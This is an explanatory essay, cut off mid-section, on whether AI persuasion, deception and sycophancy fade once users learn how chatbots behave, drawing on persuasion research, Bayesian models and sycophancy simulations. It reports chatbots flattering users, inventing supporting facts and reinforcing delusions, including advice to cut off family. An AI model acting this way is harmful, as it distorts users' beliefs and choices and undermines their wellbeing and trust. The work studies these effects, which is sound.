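# Does AI persuasion or deception lose its effect once users learn how the system behaves?

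## What it means for an AI's influence to fade

AI persuasion is the use of AI to change what people believe or choose. Most research on it now concerns chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can converse on almost any subject. These chatbots can change political attitudes and influence purchases, sometimes through sound argument and sometimes through flattery or falsehood. The obvious remedy is disclosure, which means telling people what the system is doing so they can protect themselves. Disclosure works only if an AI's influence weakens once people know how it behaves.

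Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, set up a case of this kind. People who regularly read e-books picked one title from a real catalogue, most of them with a chatbot's help. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored, and for some shoppers they instructed the chatbot to push those titles. Each shopper then chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. Afterwards the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

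One of these shoppers is pleased with her book, then learns that the chatbot praised it at length while giving each rival a single flat line. She may now want the dollar. She may keep the book but ignore the chatbot's next recommendation, or she may go on using the chatbot as before. If nobody had told her, her enthusiasm might still have cooled within a few weeks. Each of these could be taken as an answer to whether the influence faded, but they are different events.

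### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and sycophancy

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. It builds on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Some writers count threats as persuasion, while others reserve the word for appeals to reason. Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness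 coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. Calling a machine deceptive seems to presuppose that it intends to deceive. *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception by behaviour instead, which avoids having to settle whether the system believes or wants anything. On this definition, a system deceives if it regularly produces false beliefs in users and does so because it is optimising for something other than the truth.

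Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes this view and its problems. In one version, manipulation is influence that works only because the target is unaware of it. Disclosure would then end manipulation by definition, leaving nothing to test. But most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. It seems better to leave secrecy out of the definition and test experimentally how much of an effect depends on it. The AI company Anthropic still uses discovery in a rule of thumb for its Claude models. If the model expects that a person would be upset to learn of an attempt to influence them, that is a red flag for manipulation.

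Fading is not always desirable, either. An argument for vaccination does not become worse when the reader learns that a chatbot wrote it to persuade her. If she drops a well-supported belief because she finds out where it came from, the disclosure has made her beliefs less accurate.

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with and validate the user even when the user is wrong. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a popular definition, answers that match the user's beliefs in preference to true ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) widens it to include affirmation that displaces independent judgement or needed correction, whether or not the answer contains anything false, and excludes plain politeness, warmth and genuine agreement. Sycophancy is an awkward case for disclosure because users who learn of it have no one else's agenda to resent. A shopper who learns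 that a recommendation is sponsored has reason to be annoyed, since it serves somebody else's purpose, whereas a flattering chatbot pushes her further in the direction she was already going.

### Four kinds of fading

Natural decay happens when a persuasive effect shrinks over time without anyone revealing anything about the system. For example, a shopper may forget a chatbot's reasons for recommending a book, or read a review that praises a different one. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) uses the phrase for the fading that may follow any one-time lesson, whether from a chatbot or a textbook.

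Habituation is a weaker response to each further attempt because the style has become familiar. Someone who has read fifty replies that open with the same compliment may stop warming to it without suspecting anything. *Habituation to pain* quotes a psychological definition from a 2009 paper, which requires that the response decline because the stimulus repeats, not because the senses or muscles are tired. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists another characteristic, that the response recovers at least partly after a break. People also habituate to protective messages. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found that phone users heeded privacy warnings less and less over three weeks.

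The word "habituation" causes confusion because in writing about AI it often means nearly the opposite of fading influence. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) describes work that uses the word to mean passive reliance becoming normal. A user habituated in that sense is easier to influence.

Learned discounting means giving a system's later claims less weight because of what one has learned about its reliability or motives. Reversal means giving up a belief or undoing a choice after learning how it came about. The two don't necessarily occur together. The shopper might keep her book because she read a chapter and liked it, but never trust the chatbot's taste again. Or she might return the book and still let the same chatbot steer her to a pair of headphones a week later, because she thought the lesson applied only to that book.

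### A worked example

Suppose an assistant argues for a new bus lane, and a user's support for it rises from 50 to 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. The figures in this example are invented, but political conversations with chatbots do produce immediate effects of around ten points, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). After a month, 6 of the 10 points remain if nobody has told her anything, but only 3 remain if somebody has told her that the bus company was paying for the assistant's advice. Forgetting has then removed 4 points and disclosure another 3.

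Researchers can't observe the same person under both conditions, so they randomly assign people to groups and compare them. One group has the conversation, another has it and then learns who paid for it, and a control group has no persuasive conversation. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured. Without it, the comparison would mislead, because people who notice an assistant steering them are probably warier to begin with and might have changed their opinions less anyway. The persuasive effect is the difference between a group's average opinion and the control group's. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also measures it this way.

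The control group matters even more as time passes. Suppose the disclosure comes on the day of the conversation, and a local newspaper campaigns for the bus lane during the month, raising everybody's support by 2 points.

| Average support (0–100) | Before | After the conversation | After the disclosure, same day | One month later | Effect left at one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasive conversation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 52 | – |
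| Conversation, nothing revealed | 50 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 6 |
| Conversation, then disclosure | 50 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 3 |

Anyone who looked only at the middle row would credit the assistant with 8 lasting points, but 2 of them came from the newspaper. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues raise this objection to simple before-and-after comparisons in general, because people in the comparison group also keep learning and changing.

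In the table, the disclosure reduced the effect by 5 points on the day, but a month later only 3 points separate the two groups that had the conversation. The gap shrank because each group kept 60 per cent of the effect it had at the end of the first day (10 became 6, and 5 became 3), not because people had partly got over the news about the bus company. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) calls this kind of fraction, the later effect divided by the immediate one, a retention ratio. Two studies of the same disclosure can therefore report different sizes for its effect merely because one asked people at once and the other waited.

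None of this reveals how far the next attempt will move her. Let the same people have several more conversations, and then let the assistant argue about something new, say school uniforms. Newcomers who have never used it move 10 points. Experienced users who know nothing of its sponsors move 8, and experienced users who do know move 4. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, supply the arithmetic for such comparisons, which they developed for trials of decision aids such as diagnostic tools for doctors. They compare long-time users with first-time users at the same moment, so that the news and the season affect both alike. In their terms,

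effect on experienced users = effect of a first encounter + habituation effect,

or 8 = 10 + (−2) for the users who know nothing of the sponsors. Their "habituation effect" takes in every consequence of experience and can have either sign. A doctor may come to ignore a tool's alerts or come to lean on them.

The missing 2 points could come from habituation, meaning boredom with the assistant's style, or from users working out for themselves that it overstates its case. A break of some weeks would help tell these apart, because habituation should partly wear off in that time, while a lesson about the assistant's motives should last as long as people remember it. A change of style would also help. The disclosure produced the further drop from 8 to 4, which is learned discounting and could have been zero even with the same reversal on the bus lane.

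### How users find out, and what can change

Users can learn how a system behaves from labels, warnings or experience. A label is a short notice of a fact, such as "Sponsored" beside a book, and the user must work out what it implies about the surrounding advice. A warning comes before or during use and describes the behaviour itself, for example by telling users that the assistant may try to persuade them. One version of the shopping experiment used both a label and a warning. Users can also learn from experience, but only if they notice the behaviour, which is hard for a shopper who never sees the books the chatbot played down.

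Debriefing comes after the attempt and is usually the most explicit of the four. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a video and written instructions, then a compulsory quiz to check their understanding. Few people outside a laboratory get this. The nearest equivalent may be a news report about a product they already use, which they may or may not read. Companies also publish how their models ought to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for example, lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults. OpenAI acknowledges there that its models do not yet fully match the document, so a user who relied on it could expect too much of them.

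Whether an AI's influence fades once users learn how it behaves depends on what researchers measure. Belief is a rating, such as support for the bus lane. Choice is what people do, which Akbulut and colleagues record separately from belief by asking participants to commit to an action and then to commit money. Trust is how reliable or well-meaning people think the system is. Continued use is whether they come back, and it does not always follow trust. The people in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) kept using chatbots despite encountering errors, because they felt more capable with the chatbots. A user who says she trusts an assistant less but still consults it every morning remains open to its influence.

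### Reading the numbers

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers spread. If bus-lane ratings have an SD of 25, a 10-point shift is an effect of 0.4 SD, and so is a 0.6-point shift on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5. Where answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.4 SD moves an average person from the middle of the control group to above roughly 66 per cent of it. A weakness of this conversion is that the same 10 points would count as 0.8 SD in a sample whose answers spread half as widely. For choices, studies usually give the effect in percentage points. If 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another buy a product, the effect is 10 percentage points.

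Every estimate also has a margin of error, usually given as a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect but do not establish that there was none. A warning that "fails" in a small experiment may therefore still have had an effect.

Finally, people in a study often never use the AI being studied. Suppose researchers give 1,000 people access to a persuasive assistant, half never open it, and the other half's opinions move 10 points. The average effect of having access, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect, is 5 points. That is the effect on the whole population, whereas 10 points is the effect of a conversation on someone who has one.

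Researchers give three different answers to the main question. Some evidence suggests that a system's influence fades as people learn how it behaves. Other evidence suggests that people can know perfectly well what the system is doing and still be influenced almost as much. A third view is that resistance matters less than exposure, so an AI's influence depends mostly on how often people encounter it and whether they stop using it.

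## The case that people learn and the influence fades

Optimists expect people to learn to treat a persuasive chatbot much as they treat a persuasive salesman. A technique may work once or twice, but it loses most of its effect once people recognise it. The theory behind this view is mostly older than chatbots and comes from consumer research, social psychology and economics.

### Recognising a tactic

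Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics, plus assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. People also draw on what they know about the particular persuader and the topic. In an example from *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a car buyer knows that the salesman wants as much profit as he can get from the sale, and knows something about reliability ratings and typical prices.

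The central idea is that recognising a tactic changes what the message means to the person hearing it. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket suits him. He is pleased until he hears her say the same to the next three people. He now takes the remark as a sales technique rather than an opinion, so he no longer treats it as evidence about the jacket. Similarly, once the woman choosing an e-book knows that the chatbot describes every unsponsored title in a single flat line, she could stop taking the flatness as evidence that those books are dull.

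In Friestad and Wright's model, people use a sales attempt to refine their opinions of both the product and the seller. Someone who recognizes the sales tactics may still buy the car because the price is good. The model therefore predicts that influence will fall to roughly the level the facts justify, which could be well above zero.

Persuasion knowledge should also carry over from one persuader to the next. A user who has learned that chatbots can make an alternative look worse by praising it only faintly can watch for this in a chatbot she has never used. People learn about such tactics from one another too, so a whole population could become harder to persuade without each person being fooled first.

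### Arguing back

If recognising a tactic weakens it, warning people that someone is about to try to persuade them should help them resist. Psychologists were testing this by 1961, and Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled the results in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* In a typical experiment, students learn that they are about to hear a case for something they oppose, such as new compulsory final exams, then hear it and report their attitudes. In the table, negative numbers mean that the warning made people less favourable to the message's position, and positive numbers mean that it made them more favourable.

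| When and for whom | Studies | Effect of the warning (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the message, main analysis | 17 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.28 |
| After the message, topic matters to the hearer | 6 | −0.92 | −1.22 to −0.63 |
| After the message, topic matters little | 6 | −0.01 | −0.25 to 0.23 |
| After the message, with a distracting task between warning and message | 3 | +0.20 | −0.11 to 0.50 |
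| Before the message, main analysis | 20 | +0.37 | 0.28 to 0.46 |

The main result measured after the message supports the optimists, though the warnings did not make people immune. In seven studies, people who received both the warning and the message were still 0.21 SD closer to the message's position than people who received neither. In one of these, a 1986 experiment by Fukada, warned people ended 0.54 SD further from the message's position than people who heard the message without a warning, but 0.85 SD closer to it than people who heard nothing, so the warning removed about two-fifths of the persuasive effect.

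Wood and Quinn propose that people use the warning to prepare counter-arguments. The distraction studies support this, since a warning had no detectable effect on distracted participants. Two experiments that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1977 also support it. In these, people wrote down their thoughts between the warning and the message. Wood and Quinn calculate effects of −0.74 and −0.75 SD, compared with people who received neither warning nor message. The participants had moved away from the speaker's position, apparently because they had convinced themselves more firmly of their own.

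Warnings that announced an intention to persuade had an effect of −0.45 SD, hardly different from the −0.42 SD for warnings that gave only the topic and the speaker's position. If the rival explanation were right, and people simply resented attempts to control what they think, the first kind should have provoked more resistance.

The importance of the topic seems to make a large difference, but the estimate of −0.92 SD is uncertain. Two of the six experiments used to calculate it come from a single 1992 paper and report very large effects, −2.31 and −2.70 SD, with only 10 and 20 people in each group. A third experiment found more resistance on the less important topic. We can be fairly confident that people argue back harder when they care about the outcome, but not that the difference is nearly a full standard deviation.

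People who had been warned about a message but had not yet heard it shifted their opinions towards it. The shift was largest when they expected an expert (0.71 SD) and absent when they expected someone like themselves. Wood and Quinn suggest that people were protecting their self-esteem, because someone who already partly agrees with a message cannot feel gullible later. The shift almost disappeared when researchers cancelled the message. An experimenter who warned users about a brilliant chatbot and measured their opinions before they talked to it might therefore conclude that warnings backfire, even though the users had not really changed their minds.

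The forewarning studies provide less evidence about long-term effects. Wood and Quinn included only warnings given within fifteen minutes of the message, and they excluded the one usable set of attitudes measured two weeks later because they had nothing to compare it with. But the forewarning theory does seem to apply to AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used it to design a short warning that roughly halved the attitude change political chatbots produced.

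### Trust that depends on a record

People can also learn from a source's record, even if they never work out its tactics. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Speakers often gain by saying whatever produces the effect they want, true or not. If listeners believed everything, they would lose so much to liars that listening might stop being worthwhile. Since people communicate constantly, they must be fairly good at adjusting their trust.

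On this account, vigilance makes trust possible. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians walk among strangers without fear, but they loosely monitor where others are heading and pay more attention when somebody lurches. A chatbot user might likewise accept most answers without much thought and still notice when one looks wrong.

Even monkeys seem to track who is reliable. Vervet and rhesus monkeys ignore alarm calls from an individual that has repeatedly raised false alarms. Sperber and colleagues caution that the monkeys may be treating the calls as noise rather than understanding and disbelieving them. That distinction hardly matters for whether influence fades, because the monkeys stop responding to the caller either way.

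*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), an economics paper, considers someone deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain and whose actions are the only evidence of their reliability. The adviser becomes credible by being accurate repeatedly. Even an adviser with bad motives therefore has a reason to tell the truth for a while, because being believed is valuable. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports this kind of restraint in a laboratory experiment on joint ventures. Only the leader knew how promising an investment was, and the leader often stood to gain more from it than the followers did. Leaders protected their credibility by sometimes holding back advice to invest, even when giving it might have been profitable.

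*Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues that people speak honestly largely because their listeners are vigilant, an idea the philosopher Kourken Michaelian had questioned. If this applies to AI, vigilant users would both protect themselves and encourage honest advice, because a company that expected them to notice slanted advice and leave would have a commercial reason not to slant it.

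### How fast a reputation should collapse

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an idea of how quickly a user could learn. To take invented figures, suppose she is 90 per cent sure that her assistant is honest. An honest system makes a false claim 5 per cent of the time, by mistake, and a deceptive one does so 50 per cent of the time.

The sum is easiest in odds. Being 90 per cent sure means odds of 9 to 1 that the system is honest. A falsehood is ten times as likely to come from a deceptive system as from an honest one, so each falsehood she catches divides the odds by ten:

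odds after the catch = odds before × (0.05 ÷ 0.50)

One can also gauge the effect on the assistant's influence by calculating how likely she should think its next claim is to be true. This probability is the average of 95 per cent, if the system is honest, and 50 per cent, if it is not, weighted by her confidence in each possibility.

| Falsehoods caught | Odds that the system is honest | Her confidence that it is honest | Chance that its next claim is true |
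|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 90% | 90.5% |
| One | 0.9 to 1 | 47% | 71.3% |
| Two | 0.09 to 1 | 8% | 53.7% |

After a user catches the assistant in two falsehoods, they can rely on its word little more than on a coin toss. This is a simple form of learned discounting, because the user doesn't need to resent the system or understand its tactics.

Users will not catch every falsehood, however. If half of a deceptive system's claims are false and a user notices one in ten of those, she will catch a falsehood in 5 per cent of all claims and need 20 claims on average to catch the first. About 36 per cent of users will have caught nothing after 20 claims, and about 10 per cent after 45.

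The claims that pass without incident also mislead her. With an honest system, 99.5 per cent of claims would pass, and with a deceptive one 95 per cent, so each uneventful claim is slight evidence of honesty. If she counts these too, 19 of them raise her confidence that the system is honest from 90 to 96 per cent, and a catch on the twentieth lowers it only to 68 per cent. A second catch after another 19 uneventful claims lowers it to 34 per cent. Her trust still collapses, but it takes about twice as many catches to fall as far. A single long chatbot answer can contain twenty claims, so this might still take only a few days of regular use.

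### What the argument needs

The calculation assumes that users can see errors and can catch a deceptive system's lies as easily as an honest system's mistakes. A sensible deceiver would choose falsehoods that are hard to check. Suppose a user notices half of an honest system's mistakes but only a tenth of a deceptive system's lies. She is then only twice as likely to catch a falsehood from the deceptive system as from the honest one, and her confidence that the system is honest falls from 90 to 82 per cent instead of to 47.

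*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to financial markets, where insiders and gurus have unreliable private information. A wrong forecast might then be a lie or an honest mistake, and investors can't easily tell which, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

Some influence involves no factual errors, so checking facts would not reveal it. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size from the headset and was told to adapt its tone to their state. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. After the researchers disclosed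 the sensing, the advantage shrank to 0.33 points, but how far people's attitudes moved did not clearly change. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the lower ratings may also reflect tiredness or practice.

The user must also be able to recognise the source when she meets it again. The monkeys could ignore an unreliable caller because they knew which monkey was calling. A user might catch a shopping assistant in a lie, delete the app and install a rival's. If both companies use the same underlying model with similar instructions, her trust returns to 90 per cent for what is in effect the same adviser. She would have the same problem if the assistant's text reached her as a restaurant review under a human name. Persuasion knowledge is more useful than reputation in such cases, because she can still recognise a familiar trick when it comes from an unfamiliar source.

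A record is useful only if the system goes on behaving as it did before. Sobel's theory also covers situations in which an agent benefits from exploiting a good reputation. Suppose the same user thoroughly checks five claims and finds them all true. Each one nearly doubles the odds that the system is honest, and she ends up more than 99 per cent sure. If the sixth claim is a lie about where to put her savings, she will probably believe it. Even after she catches the lie, the formula leaves her about 96 per cent confident, because it treats the five true claims as evidence about a character that never changes. This can happen without any planning by the AI system, since its developer might sign a sponsorship deal and change its instructions overnight. If a company repairs a bad system, its former users may make the reverse mistake and go on ignoring sound advice.

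Finally, people need a reason to check. Vigilance takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues expect people to make very little effort when nothing is at stake. They discuss a well-known experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in which people read invented definitions such as "A Monishna is a star" and then saw whether each was true or false. When the researchers distracted participants at that moment, they tended to remember false definitions as true, which seemed to show that people automatically believe what they read. But participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When another team used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

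Suspicion also depends on circumstances. *Persuasion and attitude change* summarises research by Campbell and Kirmani, which found that people infer a persuasive motive more readily when such motives are already on their minds and they have attention to spare. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compares people focused mainly on avoiding losses with people focused mainly on gains. The two groups judged brands alike when the manipulation was blatant and when it was hidden. When it was neither, the people avoiding losses were warier, but the others became just as wary when primed to be suspicious.

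A flattering chatbot can arouse no suspicion. Suppose someone asks whether her business plan is good, and the chatbot says it is excellent. That is the answer she hoped for, and the chatbot has nothing obvious to sell her. She could show the plan to an accountant, but the praise makes that feel unnecessary. She may go on for months without catching the error that would have started to teach her how the chatbot behaves.

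## The case that knowing about the influence does not stop it

Someone who knows that an adviser is slanting the evidence still doesn't know what all the evidence would have shown. She can trust the adviser less, but unless she ignores the advice, it will still affect what she does. Economists have shown this for a listener who knows the persuader's full strategy and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Real people reason less well, and psychologists have found several ways influence can affect them even when they recognise it.

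### A judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report the full result.

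Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because any given defendant is probably innocent. With an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts 30 per cent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
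|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminates the defendant | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | 40 |

An incriminating result now means an even chance of guilt, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Even if she convicted only when guilt was more likely than innocence, the prosecutor could still get 59 convictions with an investigation that incriminated 29 innocent people instead of 30.

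The judge knows that half of the incriminated defendants are innocent but not which half, so her knowledge doesn't stop the prosecutor. It does limit him, though. If he incriminated 40 innocent people along with the 30 guilty, the chance that an incriminated defendant was guilty would fall to 43 per cent and she would acquit everyone. If she mistook every incriminating result for proof, he could get all 100 convicted. He also needs to know how cautious she is. Robertson extends the example to a judge who weighs losses more heavily than gains, and finds that the prosecutor cannot persuade her if he underestimates her loss aversion.

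Listening to the prosecutor changes the informed judge's decisions but does not make her less accurate. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number she would have got right by acquitting everyone. However, she convicts 30 innocent people who would otherwise have gone free.

The same calculation applies to a bookshop. Suppose a reader would enjoy 30 per cent of a chatbot's sponsored books, and buys one only if she thinks she has at least a 50 per cent chance of enjoying it. A chatbot that recommends every sponsored book she would enjoy, plus 3 in 7 of the others, will sell her 60 per cent of the sponsored books. The company could publish this policy beside the chat window without losing sales, because she would still have a 50 per cent chance of enjoying each book it recommends.

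However, few chatbots meet the example's assumptions, which are that the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose and that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal what it finds. If the prosecutor could forge results, he would report that every defendant had failed, and a judge who knew this would ignore him. The example therefore explains how influence can survive full disclosure when the persuader selects among truths, but it gives no reason to expect influence to survive when the persuader can lie at will.

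### A chatbot that agrees with whatever the user says

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, apply similar reasoning to flattery. They wanted to explain why some people become certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, so they simulated a perfectly rational user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

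1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 per cent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot tells her about one of them.
4. She revises her confidence using Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

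An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply is whichever one would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up. The sycophancy rate is the share of replies chosen this way. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50 to 70 per cent for leading models. The simulated chatbot has no position of its own on vaccines, so if the user changes her mind, its sycophantic replies support her new opinion.

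The user starts out undecided. In the first set of simulations she believes that the chatbot is impartial, so each reply that suggests danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each reply that suggests safety divides them by 1.5. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, which is odds of 99 to 1. She reaches those odds once the replies suggesting danger outnumber the others by twelve, since 1.5 to the twelfth power is about 130.

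With an impartial chatbot, users hardly ever become certain of the falsehood. The standard formula for a random walk puts the chance at about 0.8 per cent, even if the conversation never ended. These spirals become more common as the sycophancy rate rises. With a chatbot that always flatters, half of the users end up certain of the falsehood and the rest end up certain of the truth, but only because their early remarks happened to lean that way.

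False information alone would cause some of this. To separate its effect from that of flattery, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that makes up facts at random, regardless of what the user thinks. It also produced spirals, but fewer than the flattering chatbot at every rate above zero.

One might expect a ban on falsehoods to solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a "factual sycophant", which can choose between its two pieces of evidence but must report the chosen one truthfully. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous. The chance that at least one of the two pieces supports her is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64 per cent, whereas an impartial chatbot would report something supportive only 40 per cent of the time. If she says that vaccines are safe, the chatbot reports a sign of danger only when it has nothing else, which happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4 ×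 0.4). Writing *q* for her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next reply suggests danger is

0.64 × *q* + 0.16 × (1 − *q*).

This passes one half when *q* reaches about 71 per cent. The chatbot's facts, all true, tend to pull her back towards the truth while she is less sure than that, and to push her further into error once she is surer. In the simulations, factual sycophants caused fewer spirals than chatbots that could make things up, but even those that flattered only one time in ten caused significantly more than impartial chatbots.

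### A user who suspects flattery

Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user who reasons ideally. She knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and exactly how it would pick a sycophantic reply, but not how often it does so. At first she considers every sycophancy rate equally likely. After each reply, she updates both her estimate of the rate and her opinion on vaccines. If the chatbot agrees with her each time she changes her mind, she concludes that it is flattering her and gives its replies less weight.

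Knowing about the sycophancy helps the user on average, but a few conversations still go badly wrong. On average, her estimate of the sycophancy rate tracks the real one. She learns the truth about vaccines from a chatbot that rarely flatters, and stays roughly undecided with one that nearly always does.

| Chatbot | User who thinks it is impartial | User who knows it may flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters, and may make things up | Spirals increase with the sycophancy rate, up to 50% of conversations | Below 1.5%, but above the impartial chatbot's level at sycophancy rates of 10–50% |
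| Flatters, using only true facts | Fewer spirals, but above the impartial chatbot's level from a sycophancy rate of 10% | Below 1.5%, but above the impartial chatbot's level from a sycophancy rate of 20% |

The 1.5 per cent figure comes from the scale of the researchers' charts, as described by the marketing trade publication PPC Land.

Moderate flattery is more dangerous to an informed user than constant flattery, which is easier to detect. Spirals become rarer once a chatbot that can make things up flatters in 60 per cent or more of its replies. A chatbot that flatters with true facts is more effective against informed users. Chandra and colleagues suspect that its bias is harder to detect, and the arithmetic supports this. If a user voices each opinion half the time, a chatbot that makes things up can agree with her every time, while one that flatters with true facts agrees 74 per cent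 of the time, which is closer to the 50 per cent she would get from an impartial chatbot.

These results are less alarming than the paper's title suggests. A rational person who is 99 per cent sure of many things should expect to be wrong about one in a hundred of them, so she could avoid every spiral only by never being sure of anything. If chatbots with every sycophancy rate are equally common, as she assumes, on average no more than 1 in 99 of her conversations can ever make her 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer. This limit holds however the chatbot picks its facts, provided she knows the method. The share can be higher than 1 in 99 at some sycophancy rates only if it is lower at others.

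Chandra and colleagues point out that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who observed that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people. But knowledge would be a very successful remedy if it moved most users from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one.

The model also leaves out a great deal. It covers one yes-or-no question and a chatbot whose sycophancy rate never changes. The user has no other source of information and can't leave before the hundredth round. A conversation counts as a spiral even if the user later recovers. The researchers chose the strength of the evidence and the even starting odds somewhat arbitrarily, though they report that other values change the overall rates but not the pattern. They describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That is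 fair as a claim about reasoning, but real users can also get information from doctors, friends and newspapers.

### People who noticed and carried on

Some real users seem to have done much worse than the informed user in the simulations. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Allan Brooks became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, who draw on press reports of the transcripts, both men came to suspect their chatbots were being sycophantic, but their delusions continued to worsen.

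Neither case fits the model well. According to PPC Land, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed Brooks's chat logs and found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of exchanges and flattered him in 91 per cent. An ideal reasoner would quickly have noticed such constant flattery and stopped treating the replies as evidence. Brooks must have kept going for some reason other than the difficulty of detecting the flattery.

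The chatbot's response to doubt may be part of the explanation, since a user who takes her suspicions to the chatbot is relying on the system she suspects to assess them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people who went through delusional spirals. The chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5 per cent of messages, and sometimes dismissed counter-evidence when users raised it.

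Other people notice the flattery and don't mind. In one of the studies that Chandra and colleagues review, a participant described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating or worse, but people coping with trauma, poor mental health or isolation often sought out affirming answers for emotional support. A warning that the chatbot is affirming would only confirm that it offers what they want.

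It is hard to say how common this is. The Human Line Project, which collects reports of delusional spirals, has documented almost 300 cases, but people report such cases because they went badly, so the count would leave out someone who grew suspicious early and closed the app. There is also no way to tell whether Torres and Brooks would have gone further without their suspicions.

### Flattery that works on people who see through it

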